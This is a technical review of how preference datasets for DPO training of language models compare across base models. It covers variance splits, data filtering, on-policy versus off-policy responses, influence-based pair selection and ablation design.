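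The score is an average over 14 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The only two that come close to measuring alignment are IFEval, which tests instruction following, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a high average is mainly evidence of general ability.

| | Before DPO | TuluDPO | ORPO | UltraFeedback | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
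|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 50.09 | 53.96 | 52.09 | 51.39 | 50.44 | 50.16 |
| Gain | | 3.87 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Qwen | 56.55 | 59.56 | 58.52 | 58.39 | 57.02 | 58.11 |
| Gain | | 3.01 | 1.97 | 1.84 | 0.47 | 1.56 |

TuluDPO beats HelpSteer by 3.52 points on Llama and 2.54 on Qwen. But if one paper had reported only Qwen trained on HelpSteer, and another only Llama trained on TuluDPO, HelpSteer would look better by 3.06 points. Even before preference training, the Qwen checkpoint scored 56.55, higher than Llama did after training on any of the five datasets.

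UltraFeedback took some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, so scores on that benchmark may overstate the quality of any dataset that includes those prompts. Leaving TruthfulQA out of the average does not change how the datasets rank on either model.

### Splitting the variance

The ten final scores can be split into the parts introduced earlier: a base-model effect, a dataset effect, and a remainder that contains both interaction and noise. Let $S_{ij}$ be the score of model $i$ after training on dataset $j$. The average for model $i$ is $\bar S_{i\cdot}$, the average for dataset $j$ is $\bar S_{\cdot j}$, and the average of all ten scores is $\bar S$. Then

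$$\sum_{i,j}(S_{ij}-\bar S)^2 \;=\; 5\sum_i(\bar S_{i\cdot}-\bar S)^2 \;+\; 2\sum_j(\bar S_{\cdot j}-\bar S)^2 \;+\; \text{remainder}$$

The 5 is there because each model's average covers five runs, and the 2 because each dataset's average covers two.

Llama averages 51.61 after training and Qwen 58.32, so each is 3.356 points from the overall average of 54.96. The model term is $10 \times 3.356^2 = 112.6$. The dataset averages are much closer together, from 53.73 for HelpSteer to 56.76 for TuluDPO. The dataset term is 11.1, and the remainder is 1.5.

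The same calculation on the gains gives a very different split:

| Source | Final scores: sum of squares | Share | Gains: sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 112.6 | 90% | 0.2 | 1% |
| Dataset | 11.1 | 9% | 11.1 | 87% |
| Interaction and noise | 1.5 | 1% | 1.5 | 12% |

The dataset term is 11.1 in both columns because subtracting each model's starting score changes only the gap between the models. Their final averages differ by 6.71 points, and 6.46 of those points were there before DPO began. Removing that starting gap reduces the total from 125.2 to 12.7, of which the dataset term accounts for 11.1.

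In the same ten runs, the base model explains 90% of the variance in final scores, while the dataset explains 87% of the variance in improvement. Reporting only one of these figures can make a dataset look important or trivial. The difference in points is more useful for choosing data. Averaged over the two models, TuluDPO beats HelpSteer by 3.0 points in both final score and improvement.

### Interaction or noise?

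Djuhera and colleagues report one run for each combination of model and dataset, so the remainder could be interaction, noise or both. If it were all noise, the standard deviation from run to run would be about 0.6 points (the square root of 1.47/4, with four degrees of freedom). The difference between two datasets, averaged over both models, would also have a standard error of about 0.6. TuluDPO's average lead of 1.5 points over ORPO would be more than twice that, but ORPO's lead of 0.4 over UltraFeedback could easily be luck. If the remainder were all interaction, the small lead would be real for these two models but might not extend to a third.

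The individual benchmarks suggest some interaction between dataset and base model. The largest departure from a simple sum of their effects comes from Code-Preference-Pairs, which raised Qwen's average by 1.56 points and Llama's by only 0.07. It raised scores on HumanEval, a coding test, by about 12 points on both models. But on Llama it lowered scores on three tests of science questions and common sense (ARC-C, HellaSwag and WinoGrande) by 6 to 10 points. On Qwen, two of those scores rose slightly and the third fell by less than 3 points. The drops on Llama are probably too large and too consistent to be chance. The same three scores also fell by 5 to 6 points on Apertus 8B, one of the additional models.

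### Six more models

The other six models already had public SFT checkpoints, so their earlier post-training differed. The Llama and Qwen checkpoints were both trained on Tulu's SFT data, which might have prepared them unusually well for TuluDPO.

| Starting checkpoint | Before DPO | TuluDPO | ORPO and UltraFeedback, lower score first | HelpSteer | Code-Preference-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
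| Apertus 8B | 44.90 | 47.66 | 46.45, 46.66 | 45.38 | 45.06 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 45.04 | 48.27 | 47.08, 47.26 | 45.78 | 46.51 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 46.61 | 50.87 | 45.69, 49.55 | 46.51 | 45.92 |
| Instella 3B | 43.53 | 45.59 | 43.69, 44.88 | 43.94 | 43.72 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 34.04 | 35.31 | 34.05, 35.13 | 33.66 | 32.63 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 33.29 | 37.63 | 35.68, 36.56 | 34.99 | 35.30 |

ORPO and UltraFeedback share a column because the paper reports their results inconsistently. Its summary table and detailed tables give the same pairs of averages for all six models, but with the two datasets swapped. The swap matters a lot on SmolLM3, where one dataset raised the score by 2.9 points and the other lowered it by 0.9. The paper's text ranks UltraFeedback higher, but the benchmark scores in the detailed tables favor ORPO on five of the six models.

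TuluDPO ranks first whichever version is right. Its lead over the runner-up ranges from 0.18 points on SmolLM2 to 1.87 on Llama. Any one of those leads might be luck, but if the five datasets were equally good, the chance of the same dataset coming first on all eight models would be about 1 in 78,000.

Across all eight models, the model accounts for about 97.5% of the variance in final scores, the dataset for 1.9%, and interaction and noise for 0.6%. The dataset's share was 9% on the first two models, and it fell mainly because the eight include some very weak ones, which greatly increased the total variance. TuluDPO's average lead over HelpSteer shrank only slightly, from 3.0 points on the first two models to 2.6 across all eight.

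For gains, the model's share rises from 1% to about 28%, leaving 53–55% for the dataset and 17–18% for interaction and noise, depending on the order of ORPO and UltraFeedback. The model's near-zero share in the first calculation was therefore partly a coincidence, because Llama and Qwen improved by similar amounts on average. SmolLM2 and OLMo 2 1B started within a point of each other, but their average gains were 0.1 and 2.7.

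Part of that contrast may come from training settings. Djuhera and colleagues used the same settings for every dataset on a given model, but took the settings for each of these six models from its developers. OLMo 2 1B had a learning rate two and a half times SmolLM2's and a much lower $\beta$, while SmolLM2 went through the data twice. The 28% therefore includes differences in training, although comparisons between datasets on the same model avoid this problem.

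Of the five datasets, Code-Preference-Pairs scored highest on both coding benchmarks for all eight models, even though it ranked last or second to last on the overall average for most of them. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore put a dataset other than TuluDPO first.

### More data or better data?

Even with identical training settings, a model trains for more updates on a larger dataset. With one pass and 128 pairs per update, Llama received about 2,130 updates from TuluDPO, about 345 from ORPO, and only about 80 from HelpSteer, assuming each HelpSteer prompt supplied one pair. HelpSteer's small gains might partly reflect this shorter training.

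This is a fair comparison of the datasets as released, because size is a property of a dataset, but it does not show that TuluDPO's individual pairs are better. Comparing equal-sized samples would test that, and comparing runs with equal numbers of updates would show whether HelpSteer only needed more passes. The settings for Llama and Qwen also came from the Tulu 3 developers, who made TuluDPO, and may suit that dataset best.

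The math results show why both dataset size and composition matter. About 29% of ORPO's prompts are mathematical, compared with 17% of TuluDPO's, but TuluDPO is much larger and has over three times as many math prompts. Both Llama and Qwen scored higher on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, when trained on ORPO, and higher on the harder MATH benchmark when trained on TuluDPO.

### Disputed pairs

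Djuhera and colleagues also examined the datasets pair by pair using Magpie, a framework for labelling training data with language models. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct labelled each prompt's task, difficulty and quality. A separate reward model, FsfairX, scored the chosen and rejected responses, so the team could compare every preference label with the model's scores.

The reward model FsfairX scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one in 20–30% of pairs in TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. This happened less often in Code-Preference-Pairs, where the rejected code has deliberate bugs. HelpSteer also had the weakest prompts, with 35% rated average or worse.

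A preference label may be correct even when FsfairX ranks the two responses in the opposite order. FsfairX was itself trained on preference data, including UltraFeedback, yet its scores contradict about a quarter of UltraFeedback's labels. Some pairs contain nearly identical responses, so either order would be defensible. A second reward model, run on TuluDPO and ORPO, produced a similar overall distribution of score differences. This supports the general pattern, but the two reward models may not have contradicted the same labels.

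Retraining gives better evidence that many of these pairs hurt performance. The team removed the disputed pairs from each dataset and ran DPO again on Llama and Qwen. The average score rose in all ten comparisons, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though each filtered dataset was smaller.

The improvements from filtering are as large as many of the differences between datasets. On Qwen, filtering raised HelpSteer from 57.02 to 58.56, moving it from last place to slightly above unfiltered ORPO. On Llama, filtered UltraFeedback scored 52.85, ahead of unfiltered ORPO at 52.09. TuluDPO stayed first on both models, even when its unfiltered version was compared with filtered versions of the other datasets.

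### UltraMix

The team then combined the best parts of all five datasets into a mixture called UltraMix. They began with pairs that had a good or excellent prompt, were not very easy, and had a chosen response that FsfairX scored above the rejected one. They then dropped the quarter of these pairs with the lowest-scoring chosen responses, but dropped the lowest 80% from Code-Preference-Pairs so that code would not dominate. After removing duplicate prompts, they had 170,000 pairs.

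This first version scored only slightly higher than TuluDPO and did worse on coding and instruction following. In response, the team added 17,000 pairs, mainly for mathematics and code, and then 3,000 more for information seeking and reasoning. The final UltraMix has 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than TuluDPO.

| Starting checkpoint | TuluDPO | UltraMix | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 53.96 | 56.04 | 2.08 |
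| Qwen | 59.56 | 62.05 | 2.49 |
| Apertus 8B | 47.66 | 49.60 | 1.94 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 48.27 | 50.02 | 1.75 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 50.87 | 52.04 | 1.17 |
| Instella 3B | 45.59 | 46.88 | 1.29 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 35.31 | 36.57 | 1.26 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 37.63 | 38.74 | 1.11 |

UltraMix beats TuluDPO on every model with less data, so size can't explain its advantage. About 81% of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO, so the comparison largely tests the effect of filtering and rebalancing one dataset. The main weakness is that the team revised the mixture after seeing its scores on the same 14 benchmarks used in the comparison. Testing on six further models helps check that the advantage isn't specific to Llama and Qwen, but it can't establish whether UltraMix would also win on new benchmarks.

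It is less clear which ingredient helped. On Llama, a version with only the reward filter scored 51.74 and one with only the prompt-quality filter scored 53.29, both below TuluDPO. The paper concludes that the filters work in combination. It also credits the last 3,000 pairs with improvements across the benchmarks, but its figures suggest that other pairs changed too. Between the last two versions, the number of TuluDPO pairs rose by nearly 12,000 and the number of UltraFeedback pairs fell by almost 9,000, which could account for some of the improvement.

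### Do dataset rankings carry over between models?

*OpenDataArena* covers far more datasets, but they are for SFT, with preference data planned for later. Its stated aim is to measure a dataset's "intrinsic value". If that value were intrinsic, the datasets should rank roughly the same whichever model researchers used.

The platform trains Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, but reports how well the rankings agree only for the two Qwen models. The comparison covers 23 of the more than 120 datasets. It uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated rankings and −1 for reversed rankings.

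| Benchmarks | Rank correlation between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.90 |
| Science | 0.35 |
| Code | 0.28 |
| General | −0.32 |
| Overall | 0.44 |

Datasets that gave better results in mathematics with Qwen2.5 nearly always did so with Qwen3 too. In other are, the dataset rankings for the two models agreed poorly. One dataset of GPT-4o's mathematical answers ranked first of 23 on the general benchmarks with Qwen2.5 but 20th with Qwen3. MiroMind-M1 ranked 17th overall with Qwen2.5 and 2nd with Qwen3.

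*OpenDataArena* suggests that Qwen3 had already learned most of what the general datasets teach. That may be right, but the negative correlation is weak evidence for it. With only 23 datasets, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation stronger than ±0.41 about one time in twenty. The general, code and science correlations are all weaker than that, and the overall correlation is barely stronger.

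Training settings may also account for some of the disagreement. The platform describes the dataset as the "sole variable", yet its published settings for Qwen2.5 give long-reasoning datasets a learning rate ten times higher than for ordinary datasets, and a limit of 32,768 tokens per example instead of 4,096. The longer limit is reasonable, since responses in one of these datasets average over 14,000 tokens, but some comparisons therefore vary the training settings along with the data. For Qwen3, the paper lists only the long-reasoning settings. Several datasets that moved up the general ranking on Qwen3 consist of long reasoning, which is consistent with those settings favouring them.

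Whether a ranking of datasets holds across base models also depends on how far apart their scores are. In *Closing the Data Loop*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the platform's rankings to build new datasets, and published mathematics scores for nine datasets, which ranked in the same order on both Qwen models. Their averages ranged from 25 to 64 on Qwen2.5, so modest noise or interaction between dataset and base model would rarely change the order. On the general benchmarks, the top five existing datasets for Qwen2.5 were within two points of one another, and none of them was in the top five for Qwen3.

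LIMO, a set of 817 worked reasoning examples, shows particularly clearly that a dataset's value depends on the base model. Gao and colleagues chose it as the starting point for a general-purpose mixture because it had the highest "data efficiency" (gain per training example) on Qwen2.5. It raised Qwen2.5's overall average from 46.0 to 54.1, but Qwen3's only from 53.2 to 53.6, so its data efficiency was about twenty times as high on Qwen2.5.

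The rankings were still useful for building a dataset. The larger version of the mixture, with 506,000 examples chosen using the Qwen2.5 results, had the highest overall average in the published comparison on both models. It scored 65.6 on Qwen2.5, six points ahead of the best existing dataset, and 72.8 on Qwen3, five points ahead. LIMO can't have contributed much to these scores, since it supplied less than 0.2% of the examples. Most of the rest came from large collections of mathematics, code and reasoning problems, and the two models' rankings agree most closely on mathematics.

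## Can the same preference data help one model and harm another?

A whole preference dataset can help one model and harm another. In a 2024 experiment, DPO on the same safety data made an instruction-tuned model less toxic and its base model much more toxic. The evidence that a single preference pair can do this is weaker. Selection methods pick different pairs for different models, but the main study of the question does not show any particular pair helping one model and harming another.

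A dataset harms a model if the model scores lower than its starting checkpoint after training on it, and a single preference pair harms a model if the model would have scored higher without it. Both are stronger results than a change in the size of an improvement.

### The same safety data on two Mistral models

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) compared Mistral-7b, a base model, with its instruction-tuned version, Mistral-7b-Instruct. The training data came from BeaverTails, which has a safety label for each response. Its "harmless" part contains about 47,000 pairs in which a safe response is chosen over an unsafe one. After training, the models responded to 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and a reward model scored the responses, with higher scores for less toxic text.

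| Training on the harmless data | Mistral-7b | Mistral-7b-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.255 | 1.273 |
| DPO | −3.701 | 3.520 |
| SFT | 1.863 | 1.981 |

The two models started with almost the same score, so neither had more room to improve. Every experiment used five seeds, so a single bad run is unlikely to explain the harm. SFT on the same data helped both models, so the harm came from applying DPO with these pairs to a model that had not been through SFT. The paper suggests that a base model distinguishes good responses from bad ones too poorly for DPO to work well.

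Unsuitable training settings might also explain the harm. The team searched over adapter sizes but reports a single DPO learning rate for all models, and *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) found that good DPO settings do not transfer reliably across model sizes or datasets. Most recipes apply SFT before DPO, so reversals this large are probably uncommon in practice. A milder reversal appeared in the earlier comparison of five datasets on eight models, where Code-Preference-Pairs lowered SmolLM2's average and raised OLMo 2 1B's, but those two models also had different training settings.

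### Measuring the influence of one pair

In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to measure the value of individual pairs. The natural measure is the leave-one-out effect, the difference a pair makes to a model's validation score:

$$\text{effect}(d) = v(\theta_{D}) - v(\theta_{D\setminus d})$$

Here $\theta_D$ is the model trained on the whole dataset $D$, $\theta_{D\setminus d}$ is the model trained on everything except pair $d$, and $v$ is the score on separate validation data. Measuring this for 5,000 pairs would take 5,001 training runs.

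Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. A gradient, written $\nabla$, lists how fast a loss changes as each parameter changes. One small training step on pair $d$ moves the parameters a distance $\eta$ against the gradient of that pair's loss $\ell$. The validation loss then becomes approximately

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)\cdot\nabla \ell(\theta; d)$$

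The product of the two gradients is the pair's influence score. Learning from the pair reduces the validation loss if the score is positive and increases it if the score is negative. The full influence function also includes the inverse of a huge matrix of second derivatives, which Zhang and colleagues left out because it requires so much computation. Their score therefore estimates the effect of one more training step rather than of retraining from scratch.

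*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) compared influence functions with simple gradient similarity on one small reward-model dataset. Gradient similarity was better at finding helpful examples but possibly worse at finding harmful ones.

Both gradients come from the model in training, so a pair's influence depends on the model by definition. The formula doesn't show how much influence scores differ between real models, or how often they change sign.

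### Why middling influence worked best

Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on a sample of UltraFeedback with 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, first with SFT and then with five passes of DPO over the training pairs. After each pass, they scored every pair, sorted the pairs into three equal groups, and continued training separately on each group.

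The lowest-scoring third did harm, raising the loss on the test pairs and pushing the average margin between chosen and rejected responses below zero. The highest-scoring third helped at first, but the test loss later rose even though the average margin kept growing. That can happen when a few pairs gain very large margins while many others get worse. Only the middle third reduced the test loss steadily.

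The team suggests that the validation labels are noisy, so a pair that agrees with them extremely well may be matching the noise. They therefore proposed a truncated influence function, which keeps pairs with middling scores and drops those at both ends. The probe measured preference loss on only 300 pairs, not the quality of written answers. The same pattern appeared on both models, which supports a general rule about middling scores but is not evidence that a pair can have opposite effects on two models.

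Exact scores are expensive. Scoring the 5,000 pairs for Llama-3.2-1B took about ten hours on one H100 GPU, so the team developed two cheaper scores:

- **Loss difference** is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation data. If that copy were just one small step away from the current model, the difference would be proportional to the influence score.
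- **Implicit reward margin** is $\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, the quantity inside the DPO loss. It measures how far the model has moved towards the chosen response, relative to the reference model.

The combined method keeps pairs that fall in the middle range on both scores. It took five minutes instead of ten hours. However, the scores are imperfect substitutes for exact influence. On Llama-3.2-1B, for example, the correlation between the implicit reward margin and exact influence was 0.67 early in training but 0.06 after the fifth pass.

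### Does each model need its own selection?

The main experiments used about 49,000 UltraFeedback pairs and five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and three Pythia models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained each model using each of two preference methods, DPO and SLiC. Selecting 50–64% of the data raised the average win rate by about 9 percentage points over training on all of it, a relative increase of 13.58%. Random subsets of the same size did not produce a similar improvement, so the gain depended on which pairs were selected.

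The paper concludes that preference data quality is "inherently model dependent". Its most direct evidence is that the method selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within the Pythia family than between families. But pairs selected for one model are not necessarily bad for another, even when the selections differ. In *Less Data, Better Alignment* (2026), changing the evaluator or its instructions produced subsets that overlapped with the original selection by 71–85%, yet scores on the chat benchmark MT-Bench stayed between 7.45 and 7.48.

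A direct test would train Llama on the pairs selected for Qwen, and Qwen on the pairs selected for Llama. Zhang and colleagues do not report this test, or any pair whose removal helps one model and hurts another. They also computed exact influence only for models of up to about a billion parameters, so their results for the 8-billion-parameter models rely on the scores that take less compute. *Data-DPO* (2026) has a similar gap. Its selections for two vision-language models beat random choice, but that does not show that each model needed its own.

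The discarded pairs can improve a model when used alone, even if they make it worse when mixed with better pairs. Llama trained with DPO only on the discarded pairs beat its SFT checkpoint in 61–64% of comparisons on three benchmarks. Qwen improved on two of the three and won slightly under 50% of comparisons on the other, which has just 80 questions.

### Why another model's answers may teach less

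One reason the same preference data can affect two models differently is that a response can be typical of one model and very unusual for another. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines on-policy data as preference pairs generated by the model being trained or a recent checkpoint. Off-policy data comes from other models or from people, so a public preference dataset is off-policy for almost every model trained on it.

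The DPO loss shows why this could matter. Suppose a model assigns a log-probability of −100 to its own typical answer, which is the rejected response, and −200 to a stronger model's answer, which is the chosen one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training might raise the chosen answer to −180 and leave the rejected one unchanged. The pair's weight in the gradient would then have fallen from 0.5 to 0.12, but the model would still be $e^{80}$ times less likely to produce the chosen answer than its own. It might learn something general from the pair, such as a friendlier tone, but it would not learn to give the chosen answer.

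*P$^2$-DPO* (2026) calls it mathematically impossible to learn responses that the reference model would never generate. Strictly, that applies only to responses with a probability of exactly zero, which language models don't normally assign. Models can still learn responses that are merely improbable, but they learn them slowly.

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared off-policy and on-policy preference data on three models. The off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and the on-policy responses came from each model itself. The same reward model labelled both. The table gives win rates, corrected for answer length, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests.

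| Starting checkpoint | Before DPO | Gain from UltraFeedback's responses | Gain from own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.59 | 3.14 | 9.45 |
| Zephyr 7B after SFT | 8.12 | 12.65 | 5.58 |
| Phi-2 | 5.81 | 0.16 | −1.60 |

Llama improved three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr improved more than twice as much from UltraFeedback's as from its own. Phi-2's changes are small enough that they could be due to chance. The gaps on Llama and Zephyr are hard to reconcile with a hypothesis in *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) that the choice between the two sources makes little difference on open-ended tasks.

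Zephyr's result reversed after one round of training on UltraFeedback's responses. In the second round, its own responses added 12.51 points and UltraFeedback's added only 3.00. Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that alignment has two stages, in which a model benefits first from diverse responses and then from high-quality responses close to its own. But the reversal may simply reflect that Zephyr had better responses of its own to learn from, since the first round had raised its win rate from 8 to 21.

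Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, found a similar reversal with a much stronger source of off-policy data. A Mistral model that had been through only light post-training did better with pairs written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with its own, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did worse. They explain this as a trade-off between the quality of responses and their distance from what the model would write. Having the stronger model write only the first two to eight tokens of each response, and the model in training write the rest, worked better than either source alone, which fits their explanation.

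Evidence from 2026 is less direct. Yu, Hong and colleagues (*Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, 2026) trained a Qwen vision-language model on pairs that another team had gathered for a different model family, InternVL. DPO alone learned slowly, but after SFT on the chosen responses, it reached a lower loss and ranked more of the pairs correctly. However, this comparison covers only training curves, and the DPO losses are measured against different reference models. None of the runs used the Qwen model's own responses; SFT was meant to approximate on-policy data.

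In another experiment, Yu and colleagues sampled the model's own responses, and the results depended on how they chose the pairs. Filtering by outcome lowered the average on three visual benchmarks from 81.14 to 75.82, while scoring the responses against a detailed checklist for each question raised it to 82.69. On-policy data can therefore harm the model that generated it if the labels are too crude.

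### Stronger models are not always better teachers

The same problem arises when developers choose a "teacher" model to write SFT responses. In *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had 20 models answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five small base models on the answers. Larger teachers often gave worse results than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma-2-9b-it was a better teacher than Gemma-2-27b-it for almost every base model, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than the 405B version.

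Xu and colleagues attribute this to poor compatibility, which they measure by the base model's average loss on the teacher's responses. A response-quality score adjusted for compatibility predicted the best teachers more accurately than almost all the alternatives they tried. Teachers from the base model's family tended to do relatively well, and the best teacher for Gemma 2 2B was its own instruction-tuned version.

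Even so, the same two teachers, Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, did best across all five base models. This is consistent with a large dataset effect and a smaller interaction between dataset and base model. Some surprising results can also be explained without compatibility. In one comparison, GPT-4 did worse as a teacher than all six open models, and the team suspects that its shorter answers produced students that the benchmarks' judges scored lower.

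*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on a family of small models, describes a similar result in pretraining. The 14-billion-parameter model learned more from Mistral Small 3.1 than from the much stronger Mistral Medium 3. The teacher's post-training also mattered during SFT, when a preference-tuned version of Medium 3 was a better teacher than an SFT version. This advantage remained after the student's own preference training.

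### What helps or hurts most models

Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest that the quality of preference data is at least partly independent of the model being trained. One of their comparison methods selected pairs with an external reward model, using the same scores for every model. If quality depended entirely on the model, this filter would help some models and hurt others. Under DPO, it raised the average win rate by 4 to 5 points on all five models, roughly 40–65% of the improvement from the model-specific method. The rest might come from tailoring the selection to each model, but it might also come from the validation data or from dropping both extremes.

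Wrong labels can make a dataset harm different models alike, because a pair that rewards the worse answer should mislead almost any model. Consistent with this, Djuhera and colleagues found that removing pairs whose labels conflicted with a reward model's scores helped both models they tested, on all five datasets. But the harm from an error can also depend on the model. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that, in reinforcement learning, a reward model's mistakes are harmless when they concern responses the policy almost never produces. This may partly explain why some high-scoring reward models in RewardBench 2 worked so badly for one policy.

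Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, looked for prompts in UltraFeedback whose responses were all good and similar in quality. They trained Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3-8B on the third of the data that best fitted this description. With SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model, both models did better on every benchmark when trained on the selected third than on a random third. With DPO, LLaMA's AlpacaEval win rate was 17.73 with the selected third and 13.47 with the random third, but Mistral's was slightly lower with the selected third, at 6.65 against 6.82.

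*Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the two positions. It found that models with 2 to 9 billion parameters learned to rank 300 test pairs correctly in a consistent order. Dropping the hardest 40–50% of training pairs improved all four models tested, on two datasets, but the best cutoff depended on the model's size. On one dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B did best when trained on the easiest 64% of pairs, and the 14B version on the easiest 81%. Largely the same pairs may therefore be difficult for different models, but how many of those pairs a model can use may vary.

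If the 3B and 14B models rank the pairs in a similar order, the pairs between those two cutoffs help the larger model and harm the smaller one. This comes closer to demonstrating opposite effects than anything in Zhang and colleagues' paper, though it applies to the pairs as a group, not to any single pair. The cutoffs are the peaks of curves fitted to ten runs per model, so their exact positions are uncertain. Wrong labels do not seem to be the main reason these pairs are hard, because performance did not recover when Gao, Li and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. That test rules out most of the labels being wrong, but a sizeable minority still could be, because reversing them all would also have made the correct ones wrong.

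## Which part of a preference dataset does an ablation test?

Machine learning papers often credit an improvement to several changes at once without testing each one separately, a practice that Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. Sometimes only one of the changes helps, but readers conclude that they need them all. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a series of improvements that researchers had credited to new network designs. When another group tuned the competing designs equally well, a design that had hardly changed since 1997 gave the best results.

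A new preference dataset also changes many things at once, including the prompts and the mixture of sources. An ablation can show which change caused an improvement only if the rest of the dataset stays the same. This is often difficult because changing one part tends to change another.

### Isolating each part

| Part | Swap | What must stay equal |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Have the same models answer new prompts, and the same judge label the answers | Number of pairs, length of responses |
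| Chosen responses | Replace the chosen response in each pair | Prompts, rejected responses |
| Rejected responses | Replace the rejected response in each pair | Prompts, chosen responses |
| Labels | Have a different judge label the same responses | Prompts, text of both responses |
| Size | Train on random subsets | Mixture of sources, and sometimes the number of updates |
| Mixture | Change each source's share | Total pairs and tokens |

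Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, changed the preference labels while keeping the answers fixed. The original labels always preferred the answer of a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters over that of a 1.5-billion version. GPT-4o then relabeled the same pairs and reversed about a fifth of them. The Tulu 3 8B SFT checkpoint averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks after DPO with the original labels and 62.9 with GPT-4o's. The labels made little difference to the average, although GPT-4o's raised TruthfulQA from 57.7 to 62.4.

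When a dataset has more than two responses per prompt, relabelling can change the text that the model trains on as well as the labels. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so a new judge may choose one that was not in the original pair.

Prompts are also hard to isolate. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues trained the same Tulu checkpoint on prompts from two sources, pairing the best available response with the worst. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.9 with prompts from Open Assistant 2 and 36.5 with prompts from UltraFeedback. But the first set had 4,603 prompts and the second had 41,633, and the responses came from different places, so the 15.6-point difference can't be credited to the prompts.

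Two datasets with the same number of pairs can still provide different amounts of training. If one dataset's responses are twice as long, the model sees twice as many response tokens from the same number of pairs. Cutting the number of pairs to compensate would leave the model with fewer prompts. Unless the responses have similar lengths, a developer has to choose between matching pairs and matching tokens, or run the comparison both ways.

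### Shuffled labels and imitation

Two controls help to show whether the preferences themselves are responsible for a gain. The first is to shuffle the labels, keeping every prompt and response but deciding at random which response is the chosen one. At the start of DPO, a pair with response $a$ chosen over response $b$ has the gradient

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\big(\nabla \log p_\theta(a) - \nabla \log p_\theta(b)\big)$$

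Reversing the pair reverses the sign, so with random labels the average is zero and training has no consistent direction. If the model still improves, the cause must be something else, such as chance or picking the best of several checkpoints. The control is worth running, since even random rewards have improved some models' mathematics in reinforcement learning. (The good-answer controls in EMERGE did a similar job for harmful data.)

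Reversing all the labels is a harsher test. Geng and colleagues used it in a toy experiment where they defined a response's quality as its number of bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per response before training. After DPO on pairs where three headings were preferred to two, it wrote 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. It wrote 1.1 when the pairs were reversed and 6.1 when both responses had three headings, so the direction of the preference was clearly responsible for the change.

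The second control is SFT on the chosen responses alone, which shows how much of the gain could come from imitation. Three studies that used it got very different results. One is *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which describes a chat model that Hugging Face built from Mistral 7B.

| Study | Measure | Before | SFT on chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | AlpacaEval | 85.65 | 78.54 | 86.07 |
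| Geng and colleagues | Average of eight benchmarks | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | 12.7 | 35.8 | 36.5 |

Geng and colleagues removed strong responses from UltraFeedback before training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on it, so imitation made the model worse. Pan and colleagues used the best of five responses to each prompt, and imitation alone produced 97% of DPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. Zephyr's score fell by 7 points with the extra SFT, although Tunstall and colleagues say it had no impact. This drop is harder to explain, since the chosen responses were the highest-rated of four.

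This control needs more than one measure, as Pan and colleagues' other benchmarks show. DPO beat SFT on the same chosen responses by 3.2 points on MMLU (a broad knowledge test), 3.3 on instruction following and 5.1 on TruthfulQA. Imitating the chosen responses accounts for nearly all of the gain in chat quality but much less of the gains on these benchmarks.

### Why removing one source at a time can mislead

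Developers often test which sources in a mixture matter by removing one at a time and retraining, but this misses redundancy between sources. Suppose a checkpoint scores 50, rises to 54 when trained on source A or source B alone, and reaches 55 with both. Removing either source lowers the score by only one point, so neither looks important, even though removing both would lower it by five.

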